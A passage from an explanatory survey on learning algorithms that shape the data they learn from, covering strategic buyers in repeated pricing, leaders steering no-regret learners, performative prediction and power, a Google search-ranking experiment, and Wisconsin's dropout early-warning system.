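In general, this algorithm's regret is of order T_γ√T, where T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … is the buyer's effective horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) over many rounds. If the buyer's valuation varies randomly, Amin and colleagues use a different algorithm that tests each price for many rounds, so that a buyer who lies during the tests loses more than they can gain later by lying.

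### Why a patient buyer cannot be beaten

Amin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 for some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals T, so regret is linear in T.

The proof reduces the whole run to a single sale. A buyer with a high valuation can always copy the purchases of one with a low valuation, and will if that gives a higher total surplus. Any pricing algorithm, averaged over the run with the buyer's discounting, is therefore equivalent to a one-time sale in which the buyer reports a valuation and has no reason to lie. No such sale can collect the full valuation from every type of buyer, because buyers with high valuations would then pretend to have low ones. Repeating the sale does not help the seller if the buyer weights every round equally.

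The obstacle is that using what the seller learns about the buyer's valuation to set later prices gives the buyer a reason to hide that valuation. If the seller posted random prices that did not depend on past responses, the buyer would have no reason to lie and the seller would soon know the valuation.

When the buyer is less patient than the seller, later algorithms come much closer to the lower bound. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) showed that algorithms that only ever lower the price cannot beat √T, and introduced one that comes within a factor of about log T of the lower bound by discouraging false rejections. Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, removed the dependence on T altogether by offering two options instead of one price. For a buyer with a fixed valuation and γ = 0.9, the bounds over a million rounds compare as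 follows, ignoring constants:

| Method | Regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts after rejections (Amin and colleagues) | T_γ√T | 10,000 |
| Posted prices (Drutsa, 2017) | T_γ · log T_γ · log log T | 60 |
| Posted prices (Haghtalab and colleagues) | log T + T_γ · log T_γ | 37 |
| Two-option menus (Zuo) | T_γ | 10 |

In Zuo's method, the seller keeps an interval that contains the buyer's valuation and halves it in each phase. Suppose the interval is 0.5 to 1. The seller offers either half the item for 0.25 or the whole item for 0.625, where half an item could be a lower level of service. A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 gets a surplus of 0.15 from the first option and 0.175 from the second, so chooses the whole item. Both options give the same surplus at a valuation of 0.75, so the seller learns from the choice which half of the interval contains the valuation.

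A posted price of 0.75 would provide the same information, but the seller would earn nothing if the buyer rejected it. With a menu, the smaller option still brings in revenue, and that option includes almost the whole item as the interval shrinks. The loss per round is proportional to the width of the interval. Each phase must be about T_γ rounds longer than the last to keep lying unprofitable, but the width halves each time. The total loss is therefore of order T_γ however long the run lasts. Zuo also proved that the seller could not do better by asking the buyer to state a valuation.

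Waiting can distort price experiments even when no single buyer can influence the algorithm. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) considers a shop that randomly alternates between a price p and a discounted price p − e, with a probability q of a discount in each period. A buyer who arrives at the full price will wait for a discount if the item is worth less than

p + γqe/(1 − γ).

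With a price of 10, a discount of 1, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 14.5. Everyone who values the item between 10 and 14.5 would buy at a constant price of 10 but waits during the experiment, so the shop underestimates how much it could sell at that constant price.

### How much a changing price can add

The benchmarks in this section can be far apart or nearly the same, depending on how past prices affect demand. In the reserve model, the best stable reserve and the best fixed price are the same benchmark, because the seller must charge ∇v(y) in every round to hold the reserve at y, whatever share the buyer consumes.

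With the valuation 2√y, s = 0.5 and a constant production cost of 0.25, a fixed price of 0.5 is also close to the best price path. Starting from an empty reserve, it earns T/2 + 0.5, and no sequence of prices can earn more than T/2 + 2. Temporary discounts mostly lead buyers to purchase earlier, at a lower margin for the seller.

This changes if costs change. Suppose the unit cost is 0.25 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.5 for the next 5,000. The best fixed price is 0.75, which earns about 3,333. A seller who charges 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second earns about 3,750. A seller with zero regret against the best fixed price could therefore earn about 417 less than the best price path.

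Zuo cites a known result that if the buyer and seller discount the future equally and the seller knows only how valuations are distributed, the seller's best strategy is to post the same price in every round. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is 0.5, and it earns 0.25 per round on average. The strategic-regret benchmark is the buyer's valuation, which averages 0.5, so even this optimal seller has an average regret of T/4 over T rounds.

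## What if the affected agents are learning algorithms?

A patient buyer may reject a good offer to mislead the seller. Software that bids on a buyer's behalf usually reacts to past payoffs by a fixed rule instead of looking ahead, so a seller who knows the rule and the payoffs can predict and influence its next choice.

Many common algorithms, including EXP3 and multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. Multiplicative weights, for example, chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(η × the action's total past payoff), where η is the step size. These totals are the learner's state, and the other player's actions change them.

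### Selling to a buyer that learns

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who exploits a buyer that uses a no-regret learning algorithm. In their example, an item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of all rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer knows the item's value in each round and tracks its past payoffs separately for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round.

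Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first half of the run and charges 1 for it in the second half. A mean-based buyer then behaves as follows:

- When the value is 1, it buys throughout, because the price never exceeds the value.
- When the value is 0.5, it gains 0.5 per purchase in the first half and loses 0.5 per purchase in the second. Its total for buying stays positive until the end, so it keeps buying.
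- When the value is 0.25, it gains 0.25 per purchase and then loses 0.75. Its total reaches zero a third of the way through the second half, and it stops.

Over T rounds, the seller therefore makes a sale at a price of 1 in each of T/6 rounds and in half of the remaining T/3 rounds. Revenue is T/3, or about 3,333 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 at the best fixed price.

The buyer still has no external regret. When its value is 0.5 it breaks even overall, as it would have by never buying. But it would have done better to stop buying at the point where it stops when its value is lower. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer algorithm that also has low regret against this alternative, and proved that a seller facing it cannot earn noticeably more than by charging the best fixed price.

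A more elaborate scheme earns the seller almost the whole value of the item (0.5 per round in the example) by getting mean-based buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. If a buyer never bids above its value, the seller can still earn about 0.29 per round by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the question to any game with finitely many actions. A leader who knows both players' payoffs faces a learner with low external regret. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn per round by committing to one mixture of actions when the follower responds optimally.

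The leader can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of the others). It plays the Stackelberg mixture with a small adjustment that makes the desired response strictly best. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose one too often. If each wrong response adds at least 0.01 to the learner's regret, and its total regret over a million rounds is 1,000, it responds wrongly in at most 100,000 rounds.

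Against a mean-based learner, the leader can sometimes earn much more. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the leader picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first. This version uses 0.15 where the paper uses a small number that shrinks as the run gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.15 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
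| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the leader a payoff of −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, no column gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now let the leader play Top for 10 rounds and Bottom for 10. For simplicity, suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far, starting with Left:

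| Round | Leader plays | Totals before the round (Left, Mid, Right) | Learner plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 0, 0, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 2 | Top | 0.15, −1, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 10 | Top | 1.35, −9, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 11 | Bottom | 1.5, −10, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 12 | Bottom | 0.5, −9, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 13 | Bottom | −0.5, −8, 0 | Right | 2 |
| 20 | Bottom | −7.5, −1, 0 | Right | 2 |

The first ten rounds give Mid such a poor record that the learner avoids it for the rest of the run, although Mid is the best response to Bottom. The leader earns 2 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 16. Over a longer run with the same proportions, the leader earns about 0.85 per round. Multiplicative weights behaves similarly once the differences between the totals are large compared with 1/η.

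### Swap regret

The learner's own payoff in these 20 rounds is −0.5. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would have given it 0, so its external regret is only 0.5. But in the eight rounds when it played Right, playing Mid instead would have earned it 8.

Swap regret counts this missed gain. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each action, every time it was played, with an alternative chosen for that action. Here the best swap replaces Left with Right, for a gain of 0.5, and Right with Mid, for a gain of 8. Swap regret is therefore 8.5, and it grows linearly with the length of the run if the proportions stay the same.

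Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than T. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner plays Right, for instance, Right must be nearly a best response to the leader's average mixture, or the learner would have high swap regret. The leader could have committed to that mixture, so its average payoff in each group is at most about the Stackelberg value.

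Low external regret gives the same protection in zero-sum games and when the learner has only two actions. In other cases, the learner needs low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

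*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, however, that the leader's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that the protection needs stronger conditions in games with private information.

The leader's own guarantee also changes when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. That value assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium, but learning can lead them to correlate their actions instead.

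### Does learning serve the learner?

Low swap regret protects a player from manipulation, but the player might earn more by leading, which means committing to the best strategy given how the other will respond (its Stackelberg strategy). Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, asked when two players would both be content to use algorithms with low swap regret. If one player uses such an algorithm, the other's best reply is to play its Stackelberg strategy. Both are therefore content only if learning gives each its Stackelberg value.

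This rarely happens in games without a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises. For example, suppose a platform can audit a user or trust them, and the user can be honest or cheat. The platform's payoff comes first:

| | Honest | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | −1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Trust | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

If both sides learn with low swap regret, their average play approaches the game's only equilibrium, where the platform audits half the time, the user cheats a third of the time, and the platform loses 1.33 per round. If the platform instead commits to auditing slightly more than half the time, a learning user stops cheating, and the platform loses only about 0.5 per round. The user earns about 0 in both cases.

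Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli proved that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player can gain an amount proportional to T by abandoning low-swap-regret learning. Zero-sum games are an exception because commitment brings no advantage in them. The paper also gives games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret never loses, and may gain, by settling for the weaker guarantee of low external regret.

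Even when nobody is manipulating the payoffs, low regret doesn't determine how much a learner earns. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, compared the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights with a variant that anticipates how payoffs will change. Both have low regret, but over the long run the variant earns at least as much on every path of payoffs. Both algorithms face the same payoffs in this comparison, so it doesn't cover a leader who would give them different ones.

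### When the leader does not know the learner's payoffs

To steer the learner in the three-column game, the leader had to know that Right would overtake Left in round 13. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a leader without such knowledge cannot always reach even the Stackelberg value. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, there is a no-regret algorithm against which the leader approaches the Stackelberg value in one game but falls short by a constant amount per round in the other. A no-regret learner is allowed some regret, and it can use this to hide its payoffs from the leader.

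Steering becomes possible if the leader can estimate the payoffs accurately enough in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than T. It then needs a safety margin d, so that the desired response is better for the learner by about d than any other. If the learner's regret is f, it responds wrongly in at most about f/d rounds. The margin itself costs the leader about d per round, so the total shortfall is about

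f/d + dT.

This is lowest at d = √(f/T), where it is of order √(fT). For a learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, that is about 31,600, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially the best possible.

The leader can learn the payoffs in at least two cases. In the first, both players have two actions, and the learner always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last move. The direction of the shift shows which response is better, so the leader can use binary search to find the mixture of its own actions that makes the learner indifferent. In the second, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, with a step size and regularizer that the leader knows. The leader plays each of its actions many times and works out the payoffs from how far the learner's strategy shifts.

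Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli had earlier shown that a leader can learn its Stackelberg strategy against a broad class of no-regret learners. Their result is compatible with the impossibility result because it requires the learner's regret to be low at every point in the run, or over every stretch of it, while the impossibility result allows regret that is low only over the run as a whole.

Learning the strategy can still take impractically long. To see how a mean-based learner responds to a new mixture, the leader may have to play that mixture until it outweighs the learner's whole history. If each test doubles the length of the run, 30 tests take about a billion rounds. A learner that uses online gradient descent adapts to recent payoffs much faster, so the number of rounds is only polynomial in the number of tests.

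Watching a learner without influencing it reveals even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees a learner's choices but not its rewards. If the learner has low regret, the observer can do well by predicting that the learner's last action is the best one. But no method can always recover how much better that action is than the others, because a no-regret learner may hardly ever try the others.

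The observer can learn more from a noisier agent. Suppose the agent's estimates of its rewards become accurate over time, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^reward. If it eventually picks one action twice as often as another, the rewards differ by log 2, or about 0.69.

### How hard is the best plan to compute?

Finding the best plan is hard even when the payoffs and the algorithm are known. Deng and colleagues describe the task as a control problem whose state is the learner's running totals. Only the differences between totals matter, so a learner with three actions has a two-dimensional state. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

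*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) solves the zero-sum case for a learner using continuous-time multiplicative weights. The best plan against this learner is to play one fixed mixture of actions throughout, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find that mixture. Over the whole run, the plan earns at most log(m)/η more than the value of the game, where m is the number of actions the learner has and η is its learning rate. With 10 actions and η = 0.01, this surplus is at most about 230, however long the run lasts.

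Other games are much harder. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a small constant per round of the best plan against multiplicative weights. The proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The leader's actions are links between cities, so finding a nearly optimal plan amounts to finding a nearly optimal tour.

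*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a much broader class of mean-based learners. The problem remains hard even if the leader can mix actions and only has to compete with the best sequence of single actions. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the leader can simply respond optimally to the learner's current probabilities in each round and earn at least the value of the game. No plan can earn more than that value plus the learner's regret.

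The hardness results give learners only limited protection. They apply to games whose size grows with the length of the run, but in the three-column game above, the leader needs only one switch from Top to Bottom. A leader that knows the payoffs can also compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently in any game by solving a few linear programs.

### Steering a learner through changing games

So far the payoffs have stayed the same from round to round. In their work on nonlinear control, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden let an adversary change both players' payoffs every round and reveal them only after both have acted. The learner uses online projected gradient descent, so its probabilities y move according to

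yₜ₊₁ = projection of (yₜ + ηxₜBₜ),

where xₜ is the leader's mixture, Bₜ is the matrix of the learner's payoffs, and the projection keeps the probabilities valid. The step size η is of order 1/√T.

The leader treats y as the state and steers it with NestedOCO-UD, the version of NestedOCO for disturbances of any size. This requires mixtures of the rows of Bₜ to include every vector of length up to 1. The leader can then push the learner's probabilities in any direction, or hold them still by making every action's payoff zero. With two actions and η = 0.01, the leader can change the probabilities by about 0.007 per round, so moving one from 0.2 to 0.8 takes about 85 rounds.

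The leader's own payoff must also depend mainly on what the learner does. The leader uses its actions for steering, so it can't also choose them for their immediate reward. Let δₜ measure how much the leader's action affects its own payoff in round t, and let εₜ measure how much the learner's payoffs have changed since the previous round. Theorem 10 bounds the leader's regret against the best fixed pair of mixtures, one for each player, by an amount of order

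√T + Σₜ(δₜ + εₜ).

The εₜ terms arise because the leader has to plan with last round's payoffs. The resulting error moves the learner off target by at most ηεₜ. Since the leader can correct about η per round, this deviation adds about εₜ to the regret.

The benchmark is demanding because the learner's half of the pair need not be a best response to the leader's half. But the guarantee covers few ordinary games. In the three-column game, the leader's payoff against Right is −2 or 2 depending on its own action, so δₜ is 2 in every round. The bound therefore grows linearly and provides no guarantee.

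### Steering that helps the learners

A leader can also use its influence to make learners better off. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) simulates drivers on a road network with a shortcut that appeals to each of them but slows everyone down. Each trip takes 2 units of time if all drivers take the shortcut, but only 1.5 if they split evenly between the two older routes.

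The drivers are Q-learners, simple algorithms that keep a table of how well each route has worked under each signal they receive. A recommender with access to these tables can send each driver a signal under which the driver's table currently rates the desired route highest, without changing the travel times or forcing a choice. In the simulations, this reliably moved the drivers towards the even split, including when there were many drivers, and a larger set of signals gave the recommender more influence.

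The method depends on the drivers' tables differing between signals. Carissimo and colleagues expect it to fail with no-regret learners, which would settle on the shortcut whatever the signal. In this network, low regret would keep the drivers at the slower outcome.

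## How large are the effects in practice, and who benefits from low regret?

Carissimo and colleagues steered simulated drivers to a faster outcome. Most studies in this literature also simulate how people respond to a model, even when they use real data. The credit-scoring experiments described earlier, for example, start from real borrowers' records, but the researchers decided how those borrowers would respond.

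In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) used German employment records in a similar way. They predicted which of 41,585 people who had just lost their jobs would stay unemployed. They then simulated giving job training to the people at highest risk, varying the share from 1% to 50%, by changing each selected person's outcome from jobless to employed. The simulation shows that a guarantee on the model's accuracy weakens as the predictions change more people's outcomes, but it can't show whether training helps anyone. A real test would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

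The San Francisco parking estimates are closer to a measurement because they use actual prices and occupancy. But the city set those prices in response to demand, so the estimates are weaker evidence that past prices change demand than an experiment with random prices would be.

### Measuring a platform's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour. Let z(u) be participant u's data under the firm's current policy, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the firm took action f instead. Performative power is

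P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Suppose the promotion platform is at the stable level of 4/3, can choose any level from 0 to 3, and shifts every viewer's interest equally. Stopping promotion would lower interest by 1/3, and raising it to 3 would increase interest by 5/12. The platform's performative power is the larger of these two changes, 5/12, or about 0.42. It does not measure whether viewers would welcome the change.

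Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Compare the model that best fits the current data with the performatively optimal one. On the current data, the first has the lower loss. Evaluating each model on the data it would itself produce changes its loss by at most L_zP, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Hence

performative risk of the best fit − lowest performative risk ≤ 2L_zP.

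With L_z = 3, this bound is 2.5 in the promotion example, while the actual gain from steering is only 1/9. A firm with no performative power cannot gain from steering, and even a firm with a lot of it may gain little.

In a simple model of strategic users, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase a firm's power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that even two firms have no performative power if their services are perfect substitutes, because users can leave either one without losing anything.

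### What happened when search results moved

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own products in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much such changes matter. They built a browser extension that randomly left each search results page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. Over five months, 85 people produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

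| Change to the Google results page | Fall in clicks on the affected result |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | about 63% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Shopping box appears* | 23% for the first result |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear* | 44% for the first result |
| First result moves down one place, and both appear* | 66% |

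*Only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box.

In the first row, the share of searches that led to a click on the result fell from 43% to 24%. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible. The 66% figure is less certain, because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of the recorded events, or fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among several page layouts. The participants were also not a random sample of Google's users, because the researchers recruited them personally or by email.

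Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival's total traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They also reduce the effect by a fifth to allow for time spent in second place. The result is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%.

Only the last factor comes from the experiment. The others are assumptions that an investigator would have to replace with data on the site in question.

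The experiment also illustrates that stability is weak evidence that a ranking is good. In every order tested, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these orders were close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that are the same for everyone. However, Google's original first result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first, which suggests that the original order was better.

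These are effects of exposure and don't show that anyone's tastes changed. The extension chose a layout separately for each search, and the analysis assumes that one search's layout doesn't affect what the person clicks in later searches, which would be false if tastes changed. An experiment on tastes would have to show different groups different layouts for weeks, then give everyone the same choices and see whether the groups still chose differently.

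### Whether dropout predictions helped students

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023. It predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help high-risk students first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) examined about 215,000 students. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The risk labels were therefore informative about graduation, but these figures don't show whether the labels changed students' outcomes.

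The researchers compared students whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for a label. These students are very similar, so the label probably caused any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

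An increase of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But both intervals include zero, so the abrupt change that Farina and Perdomo cite at the cutoff may not exist.

Randomised trials of similar systems have also found little effect. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. About half the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial with 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure the effect on graduation.

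One possible explanation is that the warnings rarely led to effective help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. So the data don't show whether students received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that individual predictions may not have been necessary. Once a student's school and district were known, individual characteristics such as test scores added little information about the student's risk of dropping out. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. If help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, directing it to students in struggling schools would do as much good as directing it by individual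 predictions.

The scores could also have disadvantaged some students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have chosen White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White students. The label itself may also harm students in ways that graduation data alone would not reveal. One former student told The Markup that calling children high risk meant "not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

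### Better predictions or more predictable people

How low regret affects people depends on what the system's loss measures. The promotion platform gains by raising average interest from 1.33 to 1.5 because interested viewers are more profitable. If the loss measures only prediction error, the system has no such commercial incentive, but changing people may still reduce its loss.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, show why. Suppose that a system predicts an event with probability q and that the event then happens with probability r. The expected squared error is

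(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term measures how wrong the prediction is. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if q equals r, and it shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. A system that can influence r may therefore reduce its loss by making the outcome more predictable.

One of their examples is a drug with a placebo effect, which works better when patients expect it to. Suppose that it would cure 60% of patients if predictions had no influence, and that the actual cure rate is

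r = 0.3q + 0.7 × 0.6.

A prediction of 60% is exactly right, so it is performatively stable, with a loss of 0.24. The performatively optimal prediction is 67.5%, which raises the cure rate to 62.25% and lowers the loss to about 0.238. This prediction overstates the cure rate by more than 5 points and reduces the loss by less than 1%.

Patients benefit from the higher cure rate, though the exaggeration might lead some to choose this drug over a better one. If the drug would cure only 40% of patients, however, the optimal prediction is 32.5%, which lowers the cure rate to 37.75%. In both cases the system pushes the cure rate towards the nearer extreme. If the prediction had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the optimal predictions would be 100% and 0%, and the cure rates would be 80% and 20%.

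The same incentive could discourage a school system from helping. If a student has a 40% chance of graduating and help would raise it to 50%, the lowest possible squared error would rise from 0.24 to 0.25. A system judged only by its predictive accuracy would therefore do better if the student got no help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a starker medical example. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment as a result, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies.

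Minimising performative risk doesn't always increase side effects. When people act against a prediction, as drivers do with traffic reports, the optimal prediction can disturb behaviour less than naive retraining. For example, suppose that road A would be the quieter of two roads 60% of the time without predictions, and that drivers respond to predictions as strongly as the patients did, but in the opposite direction. Announcing 60% reduces the actual figure to 54%, while announcing the optimal 54.4% reduces it only to 55.7%. Tsoy and colleagues also find a smaller long-run shift under performative risk minimisation than under retraining. But if the app updates faster than drivers can react and their reaction is strong, the optimal predictions can make traffic swing back and forth between the roads.

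These results come from theory and simulation, with one binary outcome and a linear response. They are useful mainly because they isolate the incentive to influence people's behaviour. Even a perfectly informed system with zero performative regret may publish biased predictions and change people in ways they wouldn't choose.

People disagree about whether such influence is acceptable. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views set out by the philosopher Khosrowi. One is that predictors should use their influence for good, which would justify exaggerating a drug's success if this cured more patients. The other is that they should counteract their influence. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because using the influence can make predictions less credible and counteracting it can give up benefits.

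### Penalising changes in preferences

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising recommenders for the preference changes they induce. In the promotion example, the platform could add a penalty of four times the squared change in average interest from 1, its level without promotion. The best level of promotion would then fall from 2 to 1, average interest would be 1.25, and profit would fall from 1 to 0.75 per round.

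The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the platform has been at the stable level for years, it might measure changes from the current interest of 4/3 instead. The best level is then 5/3, and average interest rises to 1.42. Using the current state as the baseline preserves whatever influence the platform has already had. Using the interest viewers would have without promotion avoids this, but the platform would have to stop promotion to observe that interest, or estimate it with a model of its viewers.

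A penalty also applies equally to welcome and unwelcome changes. Someone may be glad that a recommender introduced them to jazz. The purpose of the Wisconsin system was to change what happened to students, so a penalty on all changes would have worked against that purpose.

### Counting people's welfare

Another remedy is to include people's welfare directly in the objective. But with the two payoffs from the first section, viewers make the same choices whether or not heavy promotion is a nuisance to them. If the platform gives viewers' payoff the same weight as its own profit, the best promotion level is 2.86 when promotion isn't a nuisance and 0.57 when it is. To choose between these levels, the platform would need evidence beyond viewing data, such as what people would pay to avoid promotion.

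Fairness rules don't avoid this problem. A rule might require a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, but a default also harms the borrower, and the lender's loss function usually leaves out that harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2018 work by Liu and colleagues showing that common fairness rules can leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than lending without them.

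### Limiting or opposing a platform's power

If neither the objective nor the data can guarantee that steering helps people, regulators could limit how much steering is possible. They could ban particular actions, such as moving competitors down the page, or make it easier for users to switch services. Performative power is useful here because researchers can put a lower bound on it by experiment without knowing why people respond as they do. The search experiment did this without Google's cooperation.

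Limits on power also restrict beneficial influence, and some influence is unavoidable. A search engine has to put some result first, and that result will get extra clicks. In theory, competition between two firms eliminates performative power, but only if their services are perfect substitutes. Real services differ, and switching between them often takes effort.

Users can also try to influence the platform themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a share a of users put a hidden signal in their data, such as a watermark in their videos, and give all those videos the same label. The platform trains on everyone's data and learns to associate the signal with that label. If a share b of ordinary data already contains the signal, the strategy succeeds with probability at least

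1 − b(1 − a)/a.

With 1% of users taking part and a signal that appears in 1 in 1,000 ordinary videos, this is about 90%. If the platform promotes videos because they get the label, and promotion raises a video's revenue by $100, each participating video earns at least $90 more on average.

The calculation assumes that the platform fits its data perfectly, that users can change the labels, and that the signal doesn't otherwise affect revenue. It also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If the platform can promote only a fixed number of videos, the group's gain may come from displacing other creators' videos, and the videos that viewers see may be no better.
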